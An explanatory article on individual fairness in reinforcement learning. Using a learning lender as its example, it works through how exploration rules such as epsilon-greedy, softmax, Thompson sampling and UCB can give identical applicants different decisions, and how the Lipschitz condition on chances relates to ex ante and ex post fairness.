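# Individual fairness and randomised exploration in reinforcement learning

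## Learning by trial and the idea of treating like cases alike

Individual fairness requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and observing the results. To learn which actions work best, the system must try some whose results are still uncertain, and many systems choose these trials at random. When the actions are decisions about people, such as loans, job interviews or medical treatments, a random trial can give two people with identical records different decisions. Whether this is unfair, and what would be lost by avoiding it, are questions for both computer science and moral philosophy.

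### A lender that learns from its own loans

Suppose a new lender receives applications one at a time. It sees each applicant's file (income, past debts, a credit score) and then approves or refuses the application. Two applicants, A and B, have identical files, so the lender cannot tell them apart, although one may repay and the other may not.

The file is the *context*, which is what the system observes about a person before deciding. Approving and refusing are the *actions*. Each action brings a *reward*, a number for how well the decision turned out. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) assign a reward of 1 − c to a repaid loan, −c to a default and 0 to a refusal, where c is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the lender's costs. If applicants with a certain file repay with probability p, approving one of them earns p(1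 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c on average, so approval is profitable when p is above c. In their worked example c is 0.7, so the bank makes money if borrowers repay more than 70% of its loans.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. "Approve everyone with a score above 650" is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1. Another policy might approve a doubtful kind of file one time in ten. If the lender applies the same policy to A and B, they have the same probability of approval, because the policy depends only on the file. But if that probability is one in ten, the lender makes a separate random draw for each of them, so one can be approved and the other refused.

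The lender does not know p, so it has to learn from results, and it sees the result only of the action it takes. Repeated choice under those conditions is a *bandit problem*, a name that comes from slot machines, and the available actions are its "arms". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the subject to a 1933 paper by Thompson. The problem is a *contextual bandit* when the reward of an arm depends on something the learner can observe first, as it does here. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel company Expedia among the documented users of contextual bandit algorithms.

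A bandit problem leaves out the effect of one decision on later ones. For example, if a borrower defaults on a loan, the default can damage the credit record that a lender sees at the next application. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) includes such effects, because actions bring rewards and also change the situation (the "state") in which later actions take place. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state and reward.

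*Regret* measures a learner's performance as the reward lost, over the whole run, compared with the best policy of the kind allowed. If applicants with some file repay 80% of the time and c is 0.7, each refusal loses the lender 0.1 on average, and a thousand refusals add 100 to its regret. Regret depends only on the lender's rewards, so it does not measure whether A and B got the same answer. Gajane and colleagues warn that it is easy to construct learners with the lowest possible regret but unacceptable results on fairness.

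### Why the lender has to explore

*Exploitation* means choosing the action that currently looks best. *Exploration* means choosing an action to learn its result. A learner that only exploits can get stuck, as Foster and Rakhlin show with an example of two options. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its single trial. The learner then never returns to it and loses an average of 1/4 in every later round, so regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. The same greedy rule would work if the learner saw what both options would have given in each round, so the failure comes from partial feedback.

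Lending provides less feedback than this, because a lender that refuses an applicant doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. Its records therefore contain outcomes only for people approved under its earlier policies, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem.

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank's lending decisions using data on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. The bank started with a fixed cut-off, recorded repayment for applicants above it, fitted a statistical model to those records and then approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 70%. They repeated this for starting cut-offs between 500 and 800, with 10,000 sampled scores each time. Some of the lower cut-offs led to nearly optimal approval rules, but those of 650 or higher led to essentially useless ones, even with more data.

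Starting with a lower cut-off only partly solves the problem, because any fixed cut-off leaves some people whom the lender never tests. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a bank that starts too strict can stay too strict through any number of updates. Their proof covers learning methods that change a rule only when it makes errors on the data. If every loan above the cut-off turns out as predicted, there are no errors, so the cut-off stays where it is.

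Their remedy is an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of applicant in the population a nonzero probability of approval. They describe tossing a coin for everybody as unacceptable or unethical in practice. Small probabilities are enough in principle, though rare approvals make the estimates noisy. They add that exploration need not be random, since the lender could approve every n-th applicant regardless of the file. This is hardly fairer to B, who may be refused the loan only for being one place behind A in the queue.

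Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, examines how much randomness a lender needs to learn well when applicants have no distinguishing features, as with A and B. The lender does not know their common repayment rate and learns it only by lending. If it values early rewards above later ones, its best policy involves no random draw. It approves everyone while its estimate of the repayment rate stays above a certain bar, and refuses everyone once the estimate falls below. The bar starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate, so the lender is most lenient at the start, when it has the least data. If the lender instead cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, the best policies keep the probability of approval above zero however bad the record looks. Random draws are therefore allowed but not required, since approving everyone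 also meets this condition. The proofs do not extend to real applicants, whose files differ.

Exploration also costs money, because some applicants below the cut-off would default. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, study a lender that begins with biased data. In their model, a lender that never explores can settle on a cut-off that is too high. They let it explore within limits. It never lends to anyone who scores below a floor, it lends with some probability to people between the floor and the cut-off, and it makes small trial loans in place of full ones. Trial loans are cheaper, but the lender learns less from them, since someone who repays a small sum on time may still default on a large one. The floor reduces losses and confines the lottery to people between the floor and the cut-off, where A and B can get different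 decisions.

A real lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its applicants. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. Almost half of the applications (180,903) had a recorded credit score below the company's minimum of 660, and none of these led to a loan. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) uses records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Of the accepted applications, 169 ended in default, a rate of about 4%. That rate doesn't show how many of the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted, because the bank had turned down the ones it thought most likely to default.

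Such gaps can change which prediction model looks best. Mansouri compared three models for predicting default by their average error in the worst 5% of cases. The model that gave defaults double weight did best among approved borrowers but came last when Mansouri estimated the errors for all applicants. The exact figures deserve limited trust because the estimate extends a pattern found among approved borrowers to scores at which nobody got a loan, and LendingClub's records contain no outcomes to check them against.

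### People as contexts and people as options

Two different set-ups appear in research on fair learning, and a result proved for one may not hold for the other.

In the lending example, each applicant is a context. When an applicant arrives, the lender looks at the file and decides whether to approve or refuse the loan. It could approve both A and B or refuse both, so it could have avoided any difference in how it treated them. They also arrive at different times, and the lender may have changed its policy in between. Hiring can also take this form. Gajane and colleagues describe a study by Li and colleagues that treated the decision to offer a first interview as a contextual bandit and tested this approach on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm.

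In the other set-up, the people are the options. In each round the lender has one loan to give and chooses among several applicants. It sees how the chosen person does but learns nothing about the rest. Exploring now means passing over the applicant who looks best in favour of one the lender knows less about. If A and B are in the same pool, no rule can give both of them the loan, so we can only compare the chance each had of being chosen.

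### Like cases

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues brought individual fairness into computer science in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their principle is that any two people who are similar with respect to a particular task should receive similar classifications. Applying it requires someone to supply a *similarity metric*, a function that measures how far apart two people are for the purpose of one decision. They want the metric to be public and open to dispute, and they expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would often propose it. They note that credit scores already serve as such a metric in lending. In their formal version, the distance between two people limits how differently they can be treated. Choosing a metric is much easier for A and B, because any metric that uses only the file puts them at distance zero.

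The idea is much older than the computer science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces it to Aristotle's maxim "treat like cases as like", in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Politics*. Aristotle distinguished numerical equality, which gives everyone the same amount, from proportional equality, which gives each person what is due to them. A lender that approves good risks and refuses bad ones can claim to respect proportional equality. Both kinds require the same treatment for A and B because, judged by their files, whatever is due to one is due to the other.

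Critics have long complained that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty, and it does leave open the main question of which respects count. Income might count and hair colour presumably does not, but the maxim alone does not establish this. It may still have more content than the critics allow. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, formalise it and show that Aristotle's principle of proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity both follow directly from it.

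Most discussion of fair algorithms concerns *group fairness*, which compares averages between groups, rather than individual fairness. A common version is statistical parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. If two groups have a thousand applicants each and the lender approves 300 from each, parity holds no matter which 300 it picks, even if it assesses one group carefully and chooses from the other by lottery. Dwork and colleagues give examples in which parity holds and the outcome is still "blatantly unfair" to an individual. In one, a firm deliberately does business with the wrong members of a group, possibly to prove a point. Parity is also a poor guide to whether a policy is any good. In the FICO simulation, the strict starting cut-offs that produced useless rules satisfied parity. The learning system in the hiring study more than doubled the share of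 Black and Hispanic candidates among those selected. That is a large gain by a group measure, but it doesn't show whether two candidates with the same application got the same answer.

Suppose that A and B belong to the same group, have the same file and are assessed under the same policy on the same day. The lender is exploring, and a random draw leads it to approve A and refuse B. Has it broken Aristotle's maxim? Philosophers read the maxim in at least two ways. Some take it as a rule of consistency, on which it is irrational to treat equal cases unequally without a sufficient reason. Others also require a justification that the lender could offer to B and that rests only on objective features of the situation. The lender has a reason for making the draw, since it must lend to somebody in order to learn, but that reason would have applied equally well if the draw had picked B.

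## How exploration gives identical people different decisions

The chance that a random draw gives A and B different decisions depends on the probability the lender's policy assigns to each action. Suppose the policy approves their kind of file with probability p, and the lender draws separately for each of them. The chance that A gets the loan and B does not is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so the probability of different decisions, called the *disagreement rate*, is 2p(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at one half when p is one half. The rate is 0.18 for a lender that approves a doubtful kind of file one time in ten, and also for one that approves it nine times in ten, since it measures inconsistency and not leniency. With more than two actions, the rate is one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities, because that sum is the chance that both people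 draw the same action.

### Epsilon-greedy and softmax

Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, the learner takes the action with the best average result so far with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks from all K actions at random with equal probability, so each action other than the current best has probability ε/K. If ε is 0.1 and approval has had the best average result for people like A and B, the lender refuses each of them with probability 0.05, because half of its exploratory draws are approvals. The disagreement rate is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. With ten actions and the same ε, it is about 0.17.

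These numbers do not depend on how much the lender knows. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), Russo, Van Roy and colleagues criticise the rule for failing to "write off" actions, however unlikely they are to be the best. A lender that keeps ε at 0.1 refuses one in twenty of its best applicants after ten thousand loans, just as it did after ten. The average loss per decision also stays constant. In an example with K actions in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025), the best action's average reward is 1/2 higher than that of the others, and exploration loses an average of ε(K − 1)/(2K) per decision. With two actions and an ε of 0.1, the loss is 25 units of reward per thousand decisions.

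Designers can lower ε as data accumulate. Foster and Rakhlin set it roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1/T, where T is the length of the run, so a run a thousand times longer has about a tenth of the exploration per decision. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a faster schedule, ε = K/(d²t), where t is the number of decisions so far and d is a number smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. With two actions and d = 0.1, every decision is random up to the 200th, and by the 10,000th the disagreement rate is just under 0.02. To choose d, the lender has to know something about the gap in advance. The inconsistency fades as the number of decisions grows, regardless of what the lender has learned about this particular file.

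One argument for keeping ε fixed is that the rewards may change. A larger ε lets the learner detect sooner that a neglected action has become the best, but it also loses more reward to exploration throughout the run. Even so, the protection is weak in the worst case. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* includes a proof that, if the rewards can change once during the run, epsilon-greedy can lose at least T/8 over T decisions, whatever the value of ε.

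*Softmax*, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on how good it looks. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the formula as

p_i = exp(m_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(m_j/τ),

where m_i is the average reward of action i so far and τ, the "temperature", controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero the learner is purely greedy, and as the temperature rises the choice approaches an even lottery. For two actions, the worse-looking one has probability 1/(1 + exp(gap/τ)). If people with A and B's file have repaid 80% of the time and c is 0.7, approving them earns 0.1 more than refusing. At a temperature of 0.1 the lender refuses with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, and the disagreement rate is about 0.39. A temperature of 1 brings it to almost 0.5, and a temperature of 0.01 cuts it below 0.0001.

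Softmax improves on epsilon-greedy by rarely picking an action that looks much worse. But it ignores how reliable the averages are, which *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) identifies as the method's crucial shortcoming. A gap of 0.1 gives the same choice probabilities after ten loans as after ten thousand. The temperature can fall over time, as ε can, but *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* keeps it fixed in its experiments because earlier tests had found no practical advantage in lowering it. If the temperature and the gap both stay fixed, how often A and B get different decisions never falls.

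### Thompson sampling

In 1933, Thompson proposed a rule whose randomness depends on the evidence. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the success rate of each action. For every decision, it draws one plausible success rate from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. When outcomes are simply success or failure, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β). It starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as α and β grow.

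Suppose the lender offers people like A and B either a short loan or a long one. It has made one short loan, which the borrower repaid, and no long ones, so the short loan has the distribution Beta(2,1) and the long loan has Beta(1,1). A draw from Beta(1,1) exceeds any given value x with probability 1 − x. The lender therefore chooses the long loan with probability one minus the mean of Beta(2,1), or 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The disagreement rate is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, close to the 1/2 that a coin toss would give. After nine short loans, all repaid, the short loan has Beta(10,1), with a mean of 10/11. The lender then chooses the untried long loan with probability 1/11, and the disagreement rate is 20/121, about 0.17.

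Under Thompson sampling, the inconsistency fades because the chance of choosing an action equals the probability, given the data, that the action is the best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three actions. The learner has tried the first two about a thousand times each, with success rates near 60% and 40%, and the third only a handful of times, with a success rate near 40%. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would divide its exploratory trials equally between the second action, which is almost certainly worse than the first, and the third, which might be better. The disagreement rate here is 0.30 under Thompson sampling and 0.13 under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, so Thompson sampling is less consistent while much remains uncertain, though it becomes more consistent later.

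The same pattern appears when the lender chooses between approving and refusing a loan. It knows that a refusal earns nothing, so under Thompson sampling it draws a plausible repayment rate and approves if the draw exceeds c. In the table below, c is 0.7, the lender starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, and 80% of earlier borrowers with the same file as A and B have repaid. Only the number of these earlier borrowers changes.

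| Repaid so far | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | Softmax (temperature 0.1) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.095 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.095 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.39 | below 0.001 |

Thompson sampling's inconsistency need not fade when two actions are equally good. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, prove this for two extreme cases. If both actions always fail, the probability of choosing each approaches one half, and the disagreement rate approaches its maximum of one half. If both always succeed, the probability of choosing the first after n₁ trials of it and n₂ of the other is (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). Whichever action gets ahead therefore tends to stay ahead, and the first action's long-run share of the choices is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The long-run disagreement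 rate then averages one third across runs. The learner loses nothing by this, since both actions give it the same reward, but the people affected may lose a good deal. If applicants repay at exactly the rate c, for example, approval and refusal are worth the same to the lender but very different amounts to B.

Designers sometimes keep the randomness on purpose. HeartSteps was a clinical trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure. The app used a form of Thompson sampling to decide, five times a day, whether to send each user a suggestion to be active. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Did we personalize?* that the probability of a message always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8 while the algorithm was making these decisions. Two users with the same probability therefore had a disagreement rate of at least 0.32, however much the algorithm had learned. This randomness helps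 researchers work out afterwards which messages caused people to walk more, and missing a suggestion to take a walk harms a user far less than being refused a loan.

### Upper confidence bounds

*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules explore without any random draw. The learner tries each action once and then always takes the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(ρ log(t − 1) / N),

where t is the number of the current decision, N is how often the learner has tried that action, and ρ sets the strength of exploration. The most common version, UCB1, uses ρ = 2. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as trials of the action accumulate and grows slowly while the learner neglects it. Given the same past data, the rule always produces the same choice, apart from ties. If A and B apply at the same moment and the lender scores both before it learns anything new, they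 get the same answer. The algorithm in the hiring study that Gajane and colleagues describe, UCB-GLM, belongs to this family.

If B applies just after A, the lender's decision can change. Suppose the lender has made 100 loans to people with this file and 40 borrowers have repaid. Refusals earn a known amount, so only approval needs a bonus, and the lender approves when the repayment rate plus the bonus exceeds c = 0.7. With ρ = 2, A's total is 0.400 + 0.303 = 0.703, and the lender approves. If A defaults, the repayment rate falls to 40/101 and the bonus shrinks slightly. B's total is then 0.396 + 0.302 = 0.698, and the lender refuses. If A had repaid, B's total would have been 0.708 and the lender would have approved the loan. After a default by A, if the next applicants also have the same file, the lender refuses B and the five people after B. It approves the one after that, despite having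 learned nothing new about repayment, because the logarithm in the bonus has grown enough to lift the total back over 0.7.

A and B could get different actions even without a random draw, and A's result is not needed to cause the difference. *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (2021) considers two actions that always give the same fixed reward, so the problem involves no chance. UCB1 still never takes the same action more than twice in a row, because the exploration bonus of the other action grows until it is larger.

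Kalvit and Zeevi show that UCB chooses equally good actions equally often in the long run, and they call this desirable for fairness. They have in mind a platform that allocates tasks to workers, where the workers are the actions, so two equally able workers get the same amount of work. When the people are the contexts, as A and B are, an even division means that half of them get one treatment and half get the other.

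### The draw, the update and earlier luck

A and B can therefore receive different decisions even without a lottery at the moment of decision. Such differences have three sources, and removing one leaves the others in place.

The *draw* can give identical people different decisions when both face the same random policy at the same time. The disagreement rate measures only this source of difference. The draw affects epsilon-greedy, softmax and Thompson sampling, but not UCB, for which the disagreement rate is zero.

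In the *update*, the learner revises its estimates after A and before B arrives, so B faces a different policy. Under a random rule, the update changes B's chances as well as B's result. In the example of short and long loans, A has a 1/3 chance of the untried long loan. If A gets it, B's chance of a long loan drops to 1/6 if A defaults and rises to 1/2 if A repays.

In systems built on neural networks, updates to the network can change decisions as much as deliberate exploration does. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied DQN, a method that trains a network to estimate the value of each action, on Atari video games. After a single adjustment of the network, the action with the highest estimated value changed in roughly 10% of all game situations. That is about the disagreement rate of epsilon-greedy at ε = 0.1, but without any random draw. In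 an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median guess was that a change of that size would take 1,000 adjustments. The changes continued at about 5% per adjustment after performance had levelled off, so many of them cannot have been improvements. In many of the games, this churn alone provided enough exploration for the agent to learn well with ε set to zero after a brief initial phase.

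*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn affects situations outside the training batch. Each training step adjusts the network on a small batch of past experience, but the same network handles every situation, so its outputs for other situations change too. If a lender used such a system, B's answer could change because the lender had just updated the network on borrowers whose files looked nothing like B's. It is uncertain how far this applies to lending, because the measurements come from video games, and Schaul and colleagues found that churn dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model, which is closer to a traditional credit score.

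*Earlier luck* is the history of draws and results that the learner accumulated before either A or B arrived. Bad luck at the start can mislead both greedy learners and learners that explore. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) finds that algorithms tuned for the lowest average regret occasionally have very large regret. The most likely cause is that the best action's first few rewards fall below its average, so the learner takes it to be inferior. If the first few borrowers with the same file as A and B happen to default, the lender may refuse everyone with that file for years.

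If one learner decides both cases at once, A and B share this luck, so it cannot lead to different decisions. It can when different copies of the same learner decide. For example, two branches of a bank could run the same software on their own customers, and A could apply at one and B at the other. HeartSteps worked this way, with the algorithm learning separately for each of its 91 users. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the algorithm's random choices alone can produce patterns like those in some users' records, which seem to show that the app had discovered what suited them. To test for this, they re-ran the algorithm 500 times per user on simulated data in which messages had no benefit, and compared how strong the patterns were with those in the real records.

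Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured a similar kind of luck in ordinary prediction models, which do not explore. They trained many models by the same method on different random samples of one dataset, then estimated how often two of the models would agree about a given person. They call this probability "self-consistency". With one common type of model on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss. Exploration should add to this luck, because an exploring learner's earlier random draws also determine which data it gets, but the experiment did not measure this effect.

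### Many decisions about the same two people

In a Markov decision process, A and B each receive a series of decisions instead of the single one considered so far. Suppose both start in the same state and the policy is epsilon-greedy with a disagreement rate of 0.095 per step. They get the same action ten times in a row with probability 0.905¹⁰, or about 0.37, so the probability that their actions differ within ten steps is about 0.63. A difference becomes more likely than not by the seventh step. With the softmax rate of 0.39 per step, it is over 99% likely within ten.

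This calculation assumes the rate is constant until the first difference. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a method for training policies, uses the same arithmetic in a proof to get an upper bound. If two policies choose different actions with probability at most α at any step, the probability that they differ at least once within t steps is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t.

After the first differing decision, the two people may no longer be in the same state. If the lender approves A and refuses B, then a year later A has a record of repayments and B does not. A policy with no randomness could now approve A's next application and refuse B's, and it would be responding correctly to different files. The disagreement rate for identical inputs would be zero from then on, even though one random draw would have caused the whole difference between their files.

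HeartSteps kept a running total of each user's recent messages, which shrank by 5% at each decision time and partly determined the user's chance of getting another message. If a random draw gave a message to only one of two identical users, that user's total was higher by 1 immediately afterwards. Two days (ten decision times) later, about 60% of that difference remained, and the app could still treat the two users differently because of it.

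Chance in the environment can also separate people over time. The next state in an MDP is partly random, so A might lose a job while B keeps one, and even a fixed, deterministic policy would then treat them differently. A fair comparison measures how much sooner or further they diverge with exploration than without it.

### Random policies and frozen policies

In the rules above, the learner estimates how good each action is and then adds exploration. *Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the policy, a formula with adjustable parameters, instead of basing choices on those estimates. The learner draws actions from the policy, observes the rewards, and shifts the parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The random draw is part of the policy, so there is no separate ε to set to zero.

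These methods often choose a quantity, such as an interest rate, instead of one option from a list. A common design computes a recommended value for the state and adds random noise from a normal distribution. Two draws almost never match exactly, so the disagreement rate is 1 whatever the amount of noise, and the size of the difference is more informative. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, A's and B's values differ by about 1.13σ on average. For interest rates with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, two people with the same file would receive rates that differ by an average of about 0.56 percentage points.

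Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, distinguish action-based from parameter-based exploration. Action-based exploration adds fresh noise at every step, so A and B can get different actions at any step. Parameter-based exploration adds noise to the policy's parameters once, at the start of a series of decisions, and then follows the resulting policy without adding more. If A and B share the same draw of parameters, they get the same action in the same state. If the learner draws new parameters for each person, A and B are subject to different policies throughout.

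Developers commonly train a random policy and then deploy it with the noise switched off. Montenegro and colleagues note that random controllers are often not reliable, safe or traceable enough for industrial use. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training with noise and then switching it off leads to the best non-random policy. With little noise during training, the learner optimises something close to the policy it will finally deploy, but it can learn very slowly or get stuck on a poor policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to problems in which the policy must also keep certain costs below a limit.

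Freezing the policy and switching off the noise remove different sources of difference between A and B. If the lender freezes its policy, A and B face the same rule whenever they apply, so updates no longer separate them, but the random draw still can. A frozen softmax policy that refuses 27% of people with their file will keep doing so, with a disagreement rate of 0.39. If the lender also switches off the noise, A and B get the same decision whenever they are in the same state.

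The effects of earlier luck remain after both steps, and freezing the policy makes them permanent. The timing of the freeze can also affect decisions. In the Atari experiments, each adjustment late in training still changed the favoured action in about 5% of situations, so a developer who stopped one adjustment earlier would have deployed a policy that acted differently in those situations.

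## Equal chances or equal outcomes: what individual fairness requires

The best-known formal definition of individual fairness limits only how much people's chances can differ, so a lender that approves A and refuses B on a random draw has not violated it.

### A limit on differences in chances

Dwork and colleagues represent a decision rule as a mapping M, which gives each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. The decision-maker then draws x's outcome from Mx. The rule is fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

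D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the similarity metric and D measures the distance between two probability distributions. This is the *Lipschitz condition*. Some later papers write the limit as L·d(x, y), where the fixed number L controls how fast chances can change from one person to the next. A small L is strict and a large one is lenient.

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences in probability:

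D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|.

A loan application has only two outcomes, so this is simply the difference in approval probabilities. If x has a 0.6 chance and y has a 0.4 chance, the distance is 0.2. The *relative metric* uses ratios instead:

D_∞(P, Q) = max_a log(max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}).

For the same two people, the relative metric gives log 1.5, or about 0.41. The two measures differ most when an outcome is rare, as exploratory approvals often are. If x has a 1% chance of a loan and y has a 0.1% chance, the total variation distance is 0.009, but the relative metric gives log 10, or about 2.3.

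Under the relative metric, a zero chance of a loan is infinitely far from any positive chance. If all distances between people are finite, a lender that gives anyone a chance of a loan must therefore give everyone a chance. The lender that Yang and colleagues model never lends below a floor and sometimes lends above it, so it would violate this version of the condition. It could satisfy the version that uses total variation distance if the chance of approval rose gradually from zero at the floor.

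Giving everybody the same distribution always satisfies the condition, so the condition alone cannot choose a rule. Dwork and colleagues add a loss for each person and outcome, and look for the mapping that minimises

the average of loss(x, a), over people x and outcomes a drawn from Mx,

while keeping D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair. With either choice of D this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

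Suppose a lender earns s − 0.5 on average from a loan to an applicant with score s. One applicant has a score of 0.48 and another has 0.52, and the condition lets their chances of approval differ by at most 0.2. The lender would like to refuse the first and approve the second, but the best it can do is give the second a chance that is 0.2 higher. Chances of 0 and 0.2 earn it as much as 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.8 and 1. If three people have a score of 0.48 for each person with 0.52, the best choice is 0 and 0.2, but if the proportions are reversed, it is 0.8 and 1. Someone with a score of 0.52 might therefore have a one-in-five chance of a loan or be certain to get one, depending on who else applies. The condition allows this because it limits only the differences between people's chances.

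Dwork and colleagues designed the scheme for a decision-maker they do not trust. Their example is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose a credit card offer for each visitor. To comply, the network would have to assign visitors to segments at random, with similar visitors having similar chances of each segment. The bank could then use the segments however it liked, because any later step that depends only on the segment would still give similar visitors similar chances of each result.

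### Before the draw and after it

A and B have identical files, so the distance between them is zero and they must have the same chance of each decision, though they need not get the same one. A fixed epsilon-greedy policy with an ε of 0.1 meets this condition, even though it gives A and B different decisions 9.5% of the time. Tossing a separate coin for each of them would also meet it.

*Ex ante* fairness concerns the chances people face before the draw, and *ex post* fairness concerns the decisions they receive afterwards. The Lipschitz condition on probabilities is ex ante. In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) say this of their own version, under which similar people get similar probabilities "although their realised assignments may differ". The condition compares people under a single policy, so it does not cover a lender that revises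 its policy after deciding on A and before deciding on B.

Ex ante fairness is hard to check without access to the policy. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. An auditor who can read the policy needs only two probabilities to prove a violation. But B, who knows only that A got the loan, cannot tell whether the decision came from a fair coin toss or from a rule that always favoured A.

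*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness ex post, requiring that any two people within a distance δ of each other receive the same decision. A and B then always get the same decision, but everyone else may have to get it too. If δ is 0.01, people with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 must get the same decision, as must people with 0.51 and 0.52, and so on. Unless there is a gap wider than δ somewhere in the population, the lender has to approve everyone or refuse everyone. The Lipschitz condition avoids this because it allows small differences in chances between similar people, which can add up to a large difference between people who are far apart.

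### Smoothing the cut-off

A deterministic cut-off at 0.5 gives someone with a score of 0.499 no chance of a loan and someone with 0.501 a certain one. The total variation distance between their outcome distributions is 1, the largest possible, however close the two scores are. A deterministic yes-or-no rule can therefore satisfy the Lipschitz condition only if it gives everyone the same answer or there is a wide enough gap between the people it approves and the people it refuses. Many ordinary rules meet neither condition. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) reports that Johnson and Jordan had already noticed the problem in their formal version of the like-cases maxim, which forbids sharp limits such as a minimum driving age.

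Exploration does not necessarily solve this problem. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, the approval chance still jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 at the point where the lender's preference changes. The jump is 1 − ε, so it disappears only when ε = 1, which is a pure lottery. UCB has no random draw and keeps the whole jump. Softmax does better because its probabilities change smoothly. If the distance between two people is the difference in their estimated repayment rates, softmax with temperature τ satisfies the condition with L = 1/(4τ), which is 2.5 when τ = 0.1. Under Thompson sampling, the approval chance rises from near 0 to near 1 over an ever narrower range of repayment rates as data accumulate, so it eventually breaks the condition for any fixed L. The same narrowing also makes it treat identical people more consistently.

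Suppose the lender smooths its cut-off on purpose, with L = 5. The chance of approval is 0 up to a score of 0.4, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.6. Applicants with scores of 0.48 and 0.52 now have chances of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0 and 1. But if each applicant gets a separate draw, two people who both score exactly 0.5 get different decisions half the time, whereas under the cut-off they would always have received the same one. There is also a 16% chance that the applicant with 0.48 gets the loan and the one with 0.52 does not.

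The table below compares slopes. It assumes that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that approving an applicant earns the lender the applicant's score minus 0.5. A lender free to use a hard cut-off would earn 125 per thousand applicants.

| Slope (L) | Scores that face a lottery | Difference in chances between 0.48 and 0.52 | Average disagreement rate for identical scores | Reward lost per 1,000 applicants |
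|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Hard cut-off | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

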